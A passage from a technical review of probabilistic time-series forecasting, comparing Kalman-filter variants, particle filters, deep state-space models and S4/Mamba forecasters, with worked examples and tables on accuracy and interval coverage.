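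$$a_2(a_1x+b_1)+b_2 = (a_2a_1)\,x + (a_2b_1+b_2)$$

so the computer can combine them in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. A thousand jumps take about ten rounds per block instead of a thousand steps. For this to work, the inference network has to draw all the jumps from the observations before it computes any state. The jumps in $q$ therefore can't respond to earlier sampled states, which again restricts the approximate posterior.

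Bansal and colleagues compared the model with five others on US climate records. A latent ODE starts from a random state and then evolves deterministically, while a latent SDE adds noise continuously. SDE Matching trains a latent SDE without simulating whole paths, and NCDSSM combines neural networks with filtering in continuous time. Latent NSF uses a normalizing flow to move the state across a time gap of any length in one step.

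| Model | CRPS | Coverage of 90% intervals | Training time per data split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent jump model | 0.258 | 84% | 7.5 minutes |
| SDE Matching | 0.259 | 96% | 33 minutes |
| NCDSSM | 0.305 | 97% | 3.6 hours |
| Latent SDE | 0.306 | 59% | 21 hours |
| Latent ODE | 0.371 | 28% | 11.5 hours |
| Latent NSF | 0.477 | 61% | 19 minutes |

The two best models have almost the same CRPS, but one's intervals are too narrow and the other's are too wide. The latent ODE's very low coverage would make sense if uncertainty about the starting state can't account for later shocks, although the models also differ in other ways. On household electricity use, the jump model's 90% intervals covered about 93% of outcomes over the next 30 minutes, and its CRPS was 9% to 13% lower than that of SDE Matching. The speed-up applies only to training. Forecasts still have to be simulated one jump at a time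 because the chance and size of each jump depend on the current state.

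## How do sigma points and particles approximate the forecast distribution?

An older way to handle a non-linear model is to keep the Kalman filter's cycle of prediction and update and approximate the steps that have no formula. Prediction then means finding the distribution of a non-linear function of the state, given the state's distribution. Suppose the state is $x\sim\mathcal N(1,0.5^2)$ and the function is $y=x^2$. The exact mean of $y$ is 1.25 and its variance is 1.125. The distribution of $y$ is skewed to the right, and $y$ can't be negative.

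### A tangent or a few chosen points

The extended Kalman filter replaces the function with its tangent at the state's mean and then applies the ordinary Kalman formulas. At $x=1$ the tangent to $x^2$ is $2x-1$, which gives $y$ a mean of 1 and a variance of $2^2\times0.25=1$. Both are too low because the tangent leaves out the curvature. Wan and van der Merwe (2000), in *The Unscented Kalman Filter for Nonlinear Estimation*, warn that such errors can make the filter diverge, meaning it loses track of the state.

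The unscented Kalman filter, which Julier and Uhlmann proposed in 1997, also treats the state as Gaussian, but it runs a few chosen states, called sigma points, through the function itself. For a state of $n$ numbers it uses the mean and $n$ pairs of points on either side of it, $2n+1$ in all. In the example there are three, with the outer two $\sqrt3$ standard deviations from the mean:

| Sigma point $x$ | Weight | $y=x^2$ |
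|---|---|---|
| 0.134 | 1/6 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1.866 | 1/6 | 3.482 |

The weighted mean of the last column is 1.25 and the weighted variance is 1.125, so both are exact. The spacing of the points affects the variance: two equally weighted points one standard deviation from the mean would give the same mean, but a variance of only 1. In general, according to Wan and van der Merwe, sigma points are accurate to the third order of a Taylor expansion when the input is Gaussian, while the tangent is accurate only to the first, and the two filters need a similar amount of computation.

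Even with the correct mean and variance, a Gaussian interval for $y$ has the wrong shape:

| Method | 90% interval for $y$ | Coverage | Outcomes above the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent | −0.64 to 2.64 | 89.5% | 10.5% |
| Sigma points | −0.49 to 2.99 | 92.8% | 7.2% |
| Exact distribution | 0.05 to 3.32 | 90% | 5% |

The tangent approximation's interval has almost perfect coverage, but only by coincidence. Both ends are too low, so no outcome falls below the interval and twice the intended share falls above it. Sigma points reduce this error but don't eliminate it, and their interval still includes negative values, which are impossible.

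When the function changes abruptly, sigma points can also get the mean and variance badly wrong. In an extreme form of the transition from the previous section, positive states jump to 3 and negative states to −3. If the current state is distributed as $\mathcal N(0.1,1)$, the true mean of the next state is 0.24. Two of the three sigma points are positive, including the heavily weighted centre, so the sigma-point estimate of the mean is 2. The extended filter does worse because it uses the tangent at 0.1, where the function is flat. It predicts 3 with no uncertainty beyond the state noise, although 46% of outcomes are near −3.

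A forecaster can draw states from the filtered distribution and simulate the non-linear model forward instead of using these Gaussians for the forecast itself. This restores the skew and the separate peaks. The approximation then affects only the model's fitted parameters and the distribution from which the forecast starts.

### Why the stated variance tends to be too small

When the emission is non-linear, both filters compute the gain from approximate covariances. Write $C_t$ for the covariance between the state and the predicted observation, and $S_t$ for the forecast covariance of the observation. The update is then

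$$K_t=C_tS_t^{-1},\qquad \hat x_{t|t}=\hat x_{t|t-1}+K_t\varepsilon_t,\qquad V_{t|t}=V_{t|t-1}-K_tS_tK_t^{\top}$$

The last formula holds only if $K_t$ is the best possible gain, which it usually isn't when $C_t$ and $S_t$ are approximate. Jiang, Shi and Moura (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration*, prove that the stated covariance is then too small on average, unless the approximation errors leave the gain unchanged. They assume that the approximations of $C_t$ and $S_t$ are right on average and that the predicted covariance is not already too large. The filter chooses the gain that minimizes the variance computed from its approximations, then reports that minimized variance, which is too optimistic for the same reason that a model's error is too low on the data used to fit it.

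In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the predicted state is 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a very precise sensor measures a cubic function of the state. The only state that matches the measurement is −2.1, but the extended Kalman filter uses the tangent at 0, which moves the estimate in the wrong direction, to 1.54, with a standard deviation of 0.01. They propose recomputing the covariances at the updated estimate and cancelling the update if the new variance exceeds the predicted one. Here the recomputed variance is about 8.8, against a predicted 2.25, so the filter returns to its prediction.

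They tested this correction with four filters on five applications, running 10,000 simulations at each noise level. They report that it often reduced errors by several orders of magnitude. The problem is worst when measurements are precise, because approximation error then makes up more of the total error. A model with a linear emission doesn't have this problem, and the correction doesn't change its results. A non-linear transition can still distort its predictions, however.

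### Weighted samples

A particle filter drops the Gaussian and represents the state's distribution by a large set of sampled states, or particles, each with a weight. In its simplest form, one cycle has three operations:

1. Move every particle forward by drawing from the transition.
2. Multiply each particle's weight by $p(y_t\mid x_t)$, the probability density of the new observation given that particle, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
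3. If a few particles hold most of the weight, resample: draw a new set in proportion to the weights and make the weights equal again.

For step 3, a common measure is the effective sample size, $1/\sum_p (w^{(p)})^2$. It equals the number of particles when the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. A filter typically resamples when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles.

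In the local-level example, the predicted level is $\mathcal N(100,2)$, the observation noise has variance 2 and the observation is 104. Three particles at 98, 100 and 102 receive weights of 0.0003, 0.047 and 0.952. Their weighted mean is 101.9, close to the exact 102, but their variance is 0.19 instead of the exact 1. The effective sample size is 1.1, so the filter would resample and probably end up with three copies of the same particle. With too few particles, the filter can be badly overconfident even if its mean is accurate.

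With enough particles, a particle filter can represent a distribution of any shape. Suppose $x\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$, and a sensor measures $x^2$ with a noise variance of 0.25 and reads 4. The state must be near 2 or −2, and a particle filter gives nearly all the weight to particles near those two values. In the extended and unscented filters, the gain is zero because $x$ and $x^2$ have zero covariance by symmetry. They therefore leave the distribution at $\mathcal N(0,1)$, which peaks at 0, even though the reading makes that value almost impossible.

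For predictions, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. In the $x^2$ example, the standard error of the estimated 95% quantile is about 0.39 with 100 samples and 0.04 with 10,000. Updates are harder when the state has many dimensions. In the local-level model, after an observation one standard deviation from its forecast, the effective sample size is about 62% of the number of particles when that number is large. If one set of particles tracked 30 independent series of this kind, the effective share would be $0.62^{30}$, less than one in a million. Ghosh, Honoré and Chatterjee (2023) write in *DANSE* that particle filters can handle non-linear, non-Gaussian dynamics but are often computationally intensive.

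### An ensemble with a Gaussian update

The ensemble Kalman filter, which weather forecasters use for very large states, moves samples through the transition as a particle filter does, but it never weights them. It estimates $C_t$ and $S_t$ from the samples, computes the Kalman gain, and shifts every sample towards the observation. All the samples keep equal weight, so a few of them can't dominate the estimate.

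With many samples, the gain in the local-level example is 0.5. For an observation of 104, a sample at 98 moves to 101 and one at 102 moves to 103. These shifts alone would halve the distances between samples and reduce the variance from 2 to 0.5, but the exact variance is 1. The standard version of the filter therefore adds a separate draw of observation noise to the observation before shifting each sample. The gain scales this noise too, which adds the missing variance of $0.5^2\times2=0.5$.

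In a linear Gaussian model, the result approaches the exact Kalman filter as the ensemble grows. In a non-linear model, the prediction step keeps skew and separate peaks, but the update uses only means and covariances. With the sensor that measures $x^2$, the gain would be close to zero, so the samples would hardly move, however large the ensemble.

Small ensembles also tend to underestimate the variance. The usual remedy is covariance inflation, which enlarges the spread by a chosen factor, but Jiang and colleagues note that finding a good factor takes extensive tuning. *CAR-EnKF* (2026) proposes an ensemble filter that adapts and recalibrates the covariance in non-linear problems.

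The table compares the four filters for a state of $n$ numbers.

| Filter | Work per prediction | Bias that more computing can't remove | Skew and several peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended | One run of the transition, plus its derivatives | Curvature, Gaussian update | Neither |
| Unscented | About $2n+1$ runs | Sharp changes, Gaussian update | Neither |
| Ensemble | One run per sample, often with far fewer samples than a particle filter | Gaussian update | Both after prediction, but the update can distort them |
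| Particle | One run per particle, and the number needed can grow exponentially with $n$ | None | Both |

### Training a network through the unscented filter

In 2000, Wan and van der Merwe combined the unscented filter with neural networks. They trained a small network on a clean chaotic series, used it as the transition function, and had the filter recover the series from a very noisy version. The unscented filter made clearly smaller errors than the extended filter. They also treated the network's weights as hidden states, so that the filter could learn them from noisy data alone.

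Du and colleagues (2022) instead use the filter to compute the likelihood for training their Deep Non-linear State Space Model. At each step, sigma points pass through the networks and yield the mean and covariance of a Gaussian for the next observation. Summing the log densities of the observations under these Gaussians, as the exact Kalman filter does for a linear model, gives an approximate log-likelihood. The method alternates between estimating the states and the network parameters. It needs no inference network because the filter estimates the states.

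Rounding errors can stop such a calculation. The update subtracts one covariance from another, and if the two are nearly equal, the result can have a negative variance. In a linear model, the Joseph form of the update avoids the subtraction:

$$V_{t|t}=(I-K_tH)V_{t|t-1}(I-K_tH)^{\top}+K_tRK_t^{\top}$$

Neither term can be negative. In the local-level example both are 0.5, the same two contributions as in the ensemble filter. Du and colleagues developed a non-linear version that keeps the covariance symmetric and positive definite. They report that it gave consistently more accurate probability forecasts than their baselines on artificial and real data.

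Unlike the ELBO (the lower bound from the previous section), the approximate likelihood used as the training objective can exceed the true likelihood. Training may therefore favour a network that bends sharply between the sigma points, where the filter doesn't evaluate it.

Two other methods avoid sigma points by working out how a network transforms a Gaussian. Kuang and Lin (2025), in *Assumed Density Filtering and Smoothing with Neural Network Surrogate Models*, use an analytic formula for the mean and covariance of a deep network's output. They recommend evaluating with cross entropy rather than root mean squared error, which ignores the predicted variances. *Sampling-Free Probabilistic Deep State-Space Models* (2023) compares its deterministic method with the unscented filter on three versions of a model. At the highest noise level, the deterministic method had a negative log-likelihood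 (lower is better) of 0.98 to 1.00, against 1.03 to 3.56 for the unscented filter. At the lowest noise level, the two methods scored about the same. Both sampling-free methods still pass on only a mean and a covariance, so the filtered distribution remains Gaussian.

### Sampling only what has no formula

Kurle, Rangapuram and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Rao-Blackwellised Particle Filters for Time Series Forecasting*, reduce the number of particles needed by sampling only part of the state. They start from a switching linear model, in which a hidden variable $s_t$, the switch, determines the matrices of a linear Gaussian model. Electricity use might follow one set of equations on working days and another on holidays. If the whole path of switches were known, the Kalman filter would be exact. Each particle therefore carries one sampled path of switches and its own Kalman filter, with mean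 $m_t^{(p)}$ and covariance $V_t^{(p)}$. The state's distribution is a weighted mixture of Gaussians, which can be skewed or have several peaks:

$$p(x_t\mid y_{1:t})\approx\sum_{p=1}^{P}w_t^{(p)}\,\mathcal N\big(x_t;\,m_t^{(p)},V_t^{(p)}\big)$$

Statisticians call this replacement of sampling by exact calculation Rao-Blackwellisation. It reduces the random error of the estimates.

In the classical model, the switches ignore the state. A bouncing ball shows why that is a problem, since whether the ball reverses depends on where it is. Kurle and colleagues let the state influence the switch, and they add a variable $z_t$ between the linear model and the data. Without external inputs, the full model is

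$$s_t=F(s_{t-1})\,x_{t-1}+f(s_{t-1})+\epsilon_t$$

$$x_t=A(s_t)\,x_{t-1}+v_t,\qquad z_t=C(s_t)\,x_t+w_t,\qquad y_t\sim p_\theta(y_t\mid z_t)$$

The noise terms are Gaussian. The switch is a continuous vector, which a neural network turns into weights for averaging a set of learned matrices. Because $s_t$ depends linearly on $x_{t-1}$, the filter can still average over the state exactly. The function $f$ and the emission $p_\theta(y_t\mid z_t)$ are neural networks, so the observations can have a complicated distribution or even be images, but the filter then has to sample $z_t$ as well as $s_t$.

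### The training objective

The filter draws $s_t$ and $z_t$ from a proposal distribution $\pi$, which multiplies the model's own prediction by a Gaussian that an encoder network computes from the current observation. The encoder steers the particles towards values that could explain $y_t$. To correct for this steering, each particle's weight changes by the factor

$$\gamma_t^{(p)}=\frac{p(y_t\mid z_t^{(p)})\;p(z_t^{(p)}\mid z_{1:t-1}^{(p)},s_{1:t}^{(p)})\;p(s_t^{(p)}\mid z_{1:t-1}^{(p)},s_{1:t-1}^{(p)})}{\pi(z_t^{(p)},s_t^{(p)}\mid z_{1:t-1}^{(p)},s_{1:t-1}^{(p)},y_t)}$$

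The Kalman filter supplies the middle density in the numerator, and averaging over the state in closed form supplies the last one. Training maximises

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sum_{p=1}^{P}w_{t-1}^{(p)}\,\gamma_t^{(p)}$$

The product of the inner sums is an unbiased estimate of the likelihood, so by Jensen's inequality the objective is, in expectation, a lower bound on the log-likelihood. With a single particle, this bound is an ELBO. Kurle and colleagues leave out the gradient's resampling term, which makes the gradient less noisy but slightly biased.

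### The Kalman variational autoencoder

The model most similar to this one is the Kalman variational autoencoder (KVAE), which Fraccaro, Kamronn and colleagues designed for video in *A Disentangled Recognition and Nonlinear Dynamics Model for Unsupervised Learning* (2017). A variational autoencoder uses one network to turn an observation into a distribution over a short code and another to turn the code back into an observation. The KVAE treats the code for each frame, which might represent the position of a ball, as the observation in a linear Gaussian model. That model's matrices are a weighted average of several sets, and an LSTM computes the weights from the earlier codes, so the dynamics can change when the ball reaches a wall.

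Once the model has sampled the codes, a Kalman smoother gives the exact distribution of the states, and training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO). When frames are missing, the smoothing is only approximate, because the matrices depend on the missing codes, which the model has to sample.

In the KVAE, the earlier codes completely determine the next matrices. Kurle and colleagues make the choice of matrices random and let the state affect it directly. They blame the KVAE's poor long-term forecasts on its reliance on its own sampled codes.

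### Experiments and ablations

The first test used noisy positions of a swinging pendulum. Kurle and colleagues trained the models on 5,000 sequences, filtered 50 steps and forecast the next 100. The model couldn't learn the dynamics without the link from state to switch, but when the link was included, the plotted forecasts followed the true path closely.

They then used the five data sets from the Normalizing Kalman Filter experiments, but scored each series separately with the CRPS. Their structured version has DeepState's hand-designed level and seasonal components and no emission network. The general version learns all its matrices and includes the emission network. The first number in each cell is for forecasts of 24 hours or 30 days, with the model updated between forecasts. The second is for a single forecast of 168 hours or 150 days. The KVAE row shows a variant that Kurle and colleagues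 improved by computing part of its objective exactly.

| Model | Exchange rates | Solar | Electricity | Traffic | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 0.009 / 0.019 | 0.357 / 0.440 | 0.057 / 0.062 | 0.120 / 0.138 | 0.281 / 0.855 |
| DeepState | 0.010 / 0.017 | 0.379 / 0.379 | 0.071 / 0.088 | 0.131 / 0.131 | 0.296 / 0.338 |
| KVAE | 0.009 / 0.018 | 0.384 / 0.393 | 0.296 / 0.305 | 0.179 / 0.221 | 0.245 / 0.317 |
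| Structured version | 0.007 / 0.014 | 0.355 / 0.358 | 0.070 / 0.091 | 0.148 / 0.206 | 0.248 / 0.345 |
| General version | 0.009 / 0.022 | 0.369 / 0.371 | 0.138 / 0.154 | 0.136 / 0.175 | 0.217 / 0.283 |

Kurle and colleagues conclude that each version does better than its closest competitor or about as well. Most of the results in the table support this, but on traffic the structured version was clearly worse than DeepState, especially over the long horizon. On electricity, the structured version's error was about half the general version's, so the built-in daily and weekly cycles helped more than flexibility did. The experiments include no coverage figures, so we can't tell whether the mixture of Gaussians made the intervals better calibrated.

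The general version also produced more accurate forecasts than the KVAE on four sets of simulated videos of objects colliding with walls. A forecast's error was the average distance its pixels would have to move to match the true image.

In the paper's supplement, Kurle and colleagues tested the encoder and the number of particles separately. On the Wikipedia data, with 32 training particles, removing the encoder raised the CRPS from 0.207 to 0.265 for the shorter forecasts and from 0.263 to 0.360 for the long one. On one of the video sets, the model without an encoder failed to learn the dynamics. Raising the number of training particles from 1 to 96 greatly improved the video forecasts but did not improve the Wikipedia forecasts, which surprised them. Since one particle gives an ordinary ELBO, the model's advantage on Wikipedia probably comes from its structure and encoder rather than from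 the tighter bound that more particles provide.

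## Where does the uncertainty come from in S4 and Mamba forecasters?

The filters in the previous section approximate a distribution over the hidden state. In structured state-space layers such as S4 and Mamba, the state isn't random, so a forecaster built from them has to get its uncertainty elsewhere.

### From a differential equation to a layer

An S4 layer starts from a linear system in continuous time, with input $u(t)$, state $h(t)$ and output $y(t)$:

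$$h'(t) = A\,h(t) + B\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,h(t)$$

Training adjusts the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$. The layer is "structured" because $A$ has a restricted form, often diagonal, that keeps the computation cheap. Since data arrive at intervals, the layer has to convert the equation into steps of some length $\Delta$. The usual method, zero-order hold, treats the input as constant within each step and solves the equation exactly:

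$$\bar A = e^{\Delta A}, \qquad \bar B = A^{-1}(e^{\Delta A}-I)B, \qquad h_t = \bar A h_{t-1} + \bar B u_t$$

If the state is a single number and $A=-0.693$, $B=0.693$, $C=1$ and $\Delta=1$, then $\bar A$ and $\bar B$ are both 0.5, and the layer computes $h_t = 0.5h_{t-1}+0.5u_t$. The steady-state Kalman filter in the local-level example uses the same update, but it also gives the level a variance of 1. The layer has no counterpart to that variance.

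There are three ways to compute the layer. The recurrence above needs only the latest state, which suits forecasting. Unrolling it gives a weighted sum of past inputs:

$$y_t = C\bar B u_t + C\bar A\bar B u_{t-1} + C\bar A^2\bar B u_{t-2} + \dots$$

The weights (0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on in the example) are the same at every time step, so a computer can calculate them once and apply them to the whole series in one convolution, which makes training fast. The third way is a parallel scan, which combines steps in pairs. Bansal and colleagues use one for their jump model.

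### What Mamba adds

S4 uses the same $B$, $C$ and $\Delta$ for every input, whereas Mamba computes them from the current input, with $\Delta_t = \log(1+e^{s(u_t)})$ for a learned linear function $s$. In the example, a large $\Delta_t$ pushes $\bar A$ towards 0 and $\bar B$ towards 1, so the new input replaces the history stored in the state. With $\Delta_t = 0.15$, the new input gets a weight of only 0.1, the same weight that DeepState's filter gave to the faulty meter reading.

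The influence of an old input is now a product of all the factors $\bar A_t$ since it arrived, so a single factor near zero erases everything before it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) gives these products as the reason Mamba is harder to analyse than related layers. Because its weights change, Mamba also can't use the convolution. It trains with a parallel scan instead, as *GAMBAS* (2025), a paper on brain scans, explains.

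Mamba's state is still a deterministic function of the inputs, so its variance given the history is zero. *Kalman Linear Attention* attributes this difference from a Kalman filter to the role of the input. In S4 and Mamba the input is a control that drives the state, whereas in a Kalman filter it is a noisy observation of a hidden state.

A deterministic state can still carry information about uncertainty. For instance, stacked layers with non-linear functions between them can compute how much a series has fluctuated lately, and the output stage can use that to widen the interval. The network has to learn this from data, because nothing in the layer's equations requires it.

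### Ways to add a distribution

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* sorts pretrained forecasters by what they output. The output stage is largely independent of the layers beneath it. Several of the study's examples are transformers, which compare time steps directly instead of updating a state.

A model with a density output predicts the parameters of a distribution and is trained to maximise the likelihood, as in DeepAR. Lag-Llama, a transformer, outputs a Student's t distribution this way. In a related design, Chronos-T5 divides the range of values into bins and predicts a probability for each. The Mamba forecaster of Pessoa and colleagues, described below, outputs a Gaussian density but uses a second network for the variance. Other models, such as FlowState, output a set of quantiles directly.

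A generator turns random noise into a whole forecast path, and the forecaster computes intervals from many such paths. Diffusion models, such as the pretrained TimeDiT, do this by removing noise in small steps, while flow-matching models, such as the pretrained Sundial, learn a velocity that carries noise to data. Alcaraz and Strodthoff's SSSD (2022) is a diffusion model with S4 layers in its denoising network.

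The last option is to add a random latent variable to a model whose layers are deterministic. KalMamba, a 2024 model for reinforcement learning, combines Mamba layers with a Kalman-style random state. A forecaster can also draw a single latent variable for the entire forecast. *Variational Streaming Flow* (2026) does this in a flow model that moves the forecast through physical time, though not specifically with S4 or Mamba layers. If a deterministic velocity depends only on the current value and time, two futures that reach the same value at the same time can't separate again. They can separate if the velocity also depends on a latent variable that differs between them. During training, an inference network computes this variable from the observed future, and at forecast time the model draws it from a learned prior.

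### A second network for the variance

Pessoa, Campitelli and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba time series forecasting with uncertainty propagation*, keep an existing Mamba forecaster, S-Mamba, for the mean $\mu_\tau$ of each future step $\tau$. A separate, fully connected network takes the same history and outputs the standard deviation $\sigma_\tau$. For $N$ training series and $T$ forecast steps, the loss is

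$$\mathcal L = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\left[\frac12\left(\frac{y^n_\tau-\mu^n_\tau}{\sigma^n_\tau}\right)^2+\log\sigma^n_\tau\right]$$

This is the negative Gaussian log-likelihood without its constant, and balances error against predicted variance as the Kalman filter's likelihood does. Pessoa and colleagues first train the mean network alone on squared error and then train both networks together.

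The method, called Mamba-ProbTSF, was first tested on two kinds of artificial series with Gaussian noise: sums of sine waves and a non-linear oscillator. On these series, the errors divided by $\sigma_\tau$ closely followed a standard normal distribution over a horizon of 96 steps. Later tests used the hourly electricity consumption of 321 customers and hourly road occupancy on freeways around San Francisco. The table shows coverage averaged over the horizon.

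| Interval | Nominal level | Electricity | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu\pm\sigma$ | 68.3% | 73% | 84% |
| $\mu\pm2\sigma$ | 95.4% | 93% | 96% |
| $\mu\pm3\sigma$ | 99.7% | 98% | – |

Only the narrowest electricity interval is conservative, although Pessoa and colleagues describe the intervals in general that way. Outcomes fell outside the widest interval about 2% of the time instead of 0.3%. When a Gaussian is fitted to heavier-tailed errors, one would expect this pattern of too many outcomes near the centre and too many far out. On traffic, the one-sigma interval was far too wide for ordinary hours, yet rare congestion still produced some very large standardised errors.

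When they also used S-Mamba to predict the standard deviation, the results on real data got much worse. They describe the failure on the electricity data as severe overestimation of the uncertainty. But they also report that the variance of the standardised errors was an order of magnitude above 1, which suggests that the predicted standard deviations were instead far too small for at least some forecasts.

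The method also failed on a random walk, $y_t=y_{t-1}+\xi_t$ with standard normal steps, where the correct forecast $\tau$ steps ahead has mean $y_P$, the last observed value, and standard deviation $\sqrt\tau$. Pessoa and colleagues attribute the failure to the deterministic dynamics inside Mamba. That explanation is doubtful, at least for the variance, because the correct standard deviations don't depend on the data and a fully connected network can output any fixed list of positive numbers. The fault more likely lies in the mean forecasts or the training. The test still shows that this design can miss a pattern built into the equations of a local-level model.

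### FlowState: a continuous forecast with nine quantiles

*FlowState* (Graf, Ortner and colleagues, 2025) is a pretrained forecasting model built around S5, a close relative of S4. Its encoder has six layers, each with a linear recurrence followed by a small non-linear network. The encoder reads a series one value at a time, after scaling each value by the mean and standard deviation of the data so far.

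The forecaster FlowState handles data recorded at different rates by multiplying the step length $\Delta$ by 24 divided by the number of observations in a seasonal cycle. For data with a daily cycle, the factor is 1 for hourly observations and 0.25 for 15-minute observations, since there are 96 a day. In the one-number example, $\bar A$ then rises from 0.5 to 0.841, so four 15-minute steps halve the old state, as one hourly step does. The layer's memory therefore covers the same length of time at either rate.

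The decoder treats the encoder's final output as coefficients $c_i$ of fixed polynomials $p_i$, and the forecast is a continuous curve:

$$\tilde y(t) = \sum_i c_i\,p_i(t)$$

Reading the curve at closer or wider intervals gives a forecast at the desired rate. The model can produce 15-minute forecasts from hourly data.

FlowState outputs nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, at every forecast step, and training minimises their average quantile loss. One pass through a long series trains the model on about 4,000 forecasts, each starting from a different point. The decoder covers only a quarter of a seasonal cycle, which is six hours for hourly data with a daily cycle. To forecast further ahead, the model treats the time between the last observation and the stretch it is forecasting as missing data. Training included such gaps, so the network could learn how much further apart the quantiles should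 be after them.

Graf and colleagues tested the components on a small version of the model. Making $\Delta$ depend on the input, as Mamba does, worsened the normalised CRPS from 0.502 to 0.521, perhaps because it interfered with the adjustment for the sampling rate. Removing that adjustment raised the score to 0.553. Restricting the state to real numbers raised it most, to 0.602. A stable diagonal system with real numbers can only decay, but complex numbers let it oscillate as it decays, so it can follow cycles.

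The widest central interval available from the nine quantiles is the 80% interval, so a retailer who needs the 95% quantile has to extrapolate. Adding quantiles to the loss can bias the forecast. In *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, Hong and Lee (2026) tested several networks, including Mamba-ProbTSF, on electricity load in California. They found that training on several quantiles could reduce the largest underestimates just by raising the whole forecast. In one severe case, the average bias grew from 109 to 1,862 megawatts. They therefore add penalties for bias and for overestimating too often.

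### What a random state does differently

Missing data show why a forecaster needs a variance for the state. Suppose five readings are missing in the local-level example. In the Kalman filter, the variance of the level rises to 7 by the time of the next reading, so that reading gets a weight of 7/9, or 0.78, instead of the usual 0.5. The one-number S4 layer needs an input at every step. If the forecaster fills the gap with the layer's own estimate, the state stays where it should, but the next real reading still gets a weight of 0.5. Stretching $\Delta$ to span the gap raises the weight to 0.98, which is too high. A larger network can learn a better response if its inputs mark the gap and its training data contain similar ones.

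In the local-level model, the forecast variance grows with the horizon $h$ as $3+h$ because each step adds state noise. Mamba-ProbTSF and FlowState have to learn the spread at each horizon from examples. This helps when real errors grow in some other way, but nothing prevents an interval from narrowing where it should widen.

Separate forecasts for each step also don't describe how the steps move together. Pessoa and colleagues treat future values as independent given the past, which understates the variance of their total. The error is small in the earlier two-day example but grows with the number of steps. For the next 24 values of the local-level model, assuming independence would give the total a variance of 372 instead of 5,524, and its 95% interval would cover only 39% of outcomes. FlowState's quantiles don't specify the dependence between steps, so they don't determine the distribution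 of a total either.

A forecaster can obtain coherent paths from S4 or Mamba layers by drawing one value at a time and feeding it back as input, as DeepAR does. The states then differ between paths, although each state update is deterministic. Mamba suits this procedure because, as *DeMa* (2026) points out, it only updates a fixed-size state, while a transformer's stored record of the past keeps growing.

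In a random-state model, the transition itself generates the paths. Ruder and Wojnowicz (2026), in *Diffusion-Driven State Space Models*, demonstrated this on an artificial series whose state shrinks by a tenth at each step and then jumps 4 units up or down with equal probability. They replaced the usual Gaussian transition with a diffusion model, which generates each new state from noise, given the previous state. Its one-step forecasts had a peak for each direction of jump, and the simulated paths resembled the data. A deep Kalman filter with Gaussian transitions put probability between the peaks, where outcomes almost never fall. They haven't yet tested the diffusion model on real series.

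### Putting the variance back

Some recent layers run a Kalman filter inside the network. *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Luis, 2024) introduces one that can replace an ordinary recurrent layer and computes its updates with a parallel scan. The layer did best on tasks where good decisions depend on how uncertain the state is.

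*Kalman Linear Attention*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, applies the idea to language models. Each layer treats its input as a noisy observation and tracks the precision $\lambda_t$ of each state entry, which is 1 divided by its variance:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{t-1}}{\bar a^2+\bar p\,\lambda_{t-1}}+\phi_t$$

Here $\bar a$ is the decay of the state, $\bar p$ is the variance of the state noise, and $\phi_t$ is the precision that the new input adds. The first term is the precision left after the prediction step. With the local-level values $\bar a=1$, $\bar p=1$ and $\phi_t=0.5$, a precision of 1 stays at 1 from one step to the next, which matches the filtered variance of 1.

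This nonlinear update is a ratio of two linear expressions in $\lambda_{t-1}$, and multiplying 2×2 matrices combines two such updates into one of the same form. A scan can therefore process the steps in parallel. On sequences of 2,048 steps, the fastest version trained about 350 times faster than a Kalman filter that runs step by step.

Without the state noise, the precision in the example would grow by 0.5 with every input, and after 100 inputs a new one would get a weight of only 0.01. Removing the noise from the layer lowered accuracy on artificial sequence tasks by 4.7 percentage points on average, and by 14.9 points on a selective copying task.

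The paper doesn't claim that these variances are calibrated. The variances describe hidden features rather than the series, and each layer passes only its mean to the next. To produce prediction intervals, a forecaster would have to repeat the prediction step beyond the last observation and convert the features' variance into a variance for the series, which neither paper tests.

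## Are the intervals calibrated in practice, and why do they fail?

The main texts on DeepState, the Normalizing Kalman Filter and the forecaster of Li and colleagues don't show whether the prediction intervals are calibrated in practice. They report scores such as the CRPS, which mix calibration with sharpness, but not the share of outcomes that fell inside the intervals.

Later work on such models mostly still doesn't report how often the models' own intervals contain the outcome. Jung, Kwak and colleagues (2020), in *A Worrying Analysis of Probabilistic Time-series Models for Sales Forecasting*, ran DeepState on the daily sales of 6,032 online shops and scored its 10% and 90% quantiles. They could easily have computed the coverage of the 80% interval between those quantiles, but their results table gives only the quantile loss. *Deep Switching State Space Model (DS³M) for Nonlinear Time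 Series Forecasting* (2021) introduces a deep model that switches between regimes, but its only evidence on calibration is a set of plots and the remark that 90% intervals "cover most" of the observations. Lu, Findling and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Regime-Switching Forecasts with Distribution-Free Uncertainty*, call the same model's own uncertainty fragile when a series changes abruptly or has heavy-tailed errors, but their table gives coverage only after a correction.

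### Measured coverage of models with a random state

Cohen, Charbit and Le Corff (2023) provide the clearest measurement in *Last layer state space model for representation learning and uncertainty quantification*. They train a three-layer recurrent network by minimising squared error, then freeze it and add a small non-linear state-space model on top, which they fit with a particle filter of 100 particles. Only this small model is random, which keeps the particle filter's computation manageable.

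Cohen and colleagues forecast the oil temperature of an electricity transformer over 24 hours, given the previous 24 hours and the power loads for the whole period. They compared their model with a linear Gaussian state-space model and with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 100 times, switching off a random share of its units each time, and takes the interval from the spread of the results.

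| Model | Root mean squared error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| State-space last layer | 0.24 | 98% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 1% of units off | 0.25 | 59% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 5% of units off | 0.28 | 65% |
| Linear Gaussian state-space model | 0.44 | 85% |

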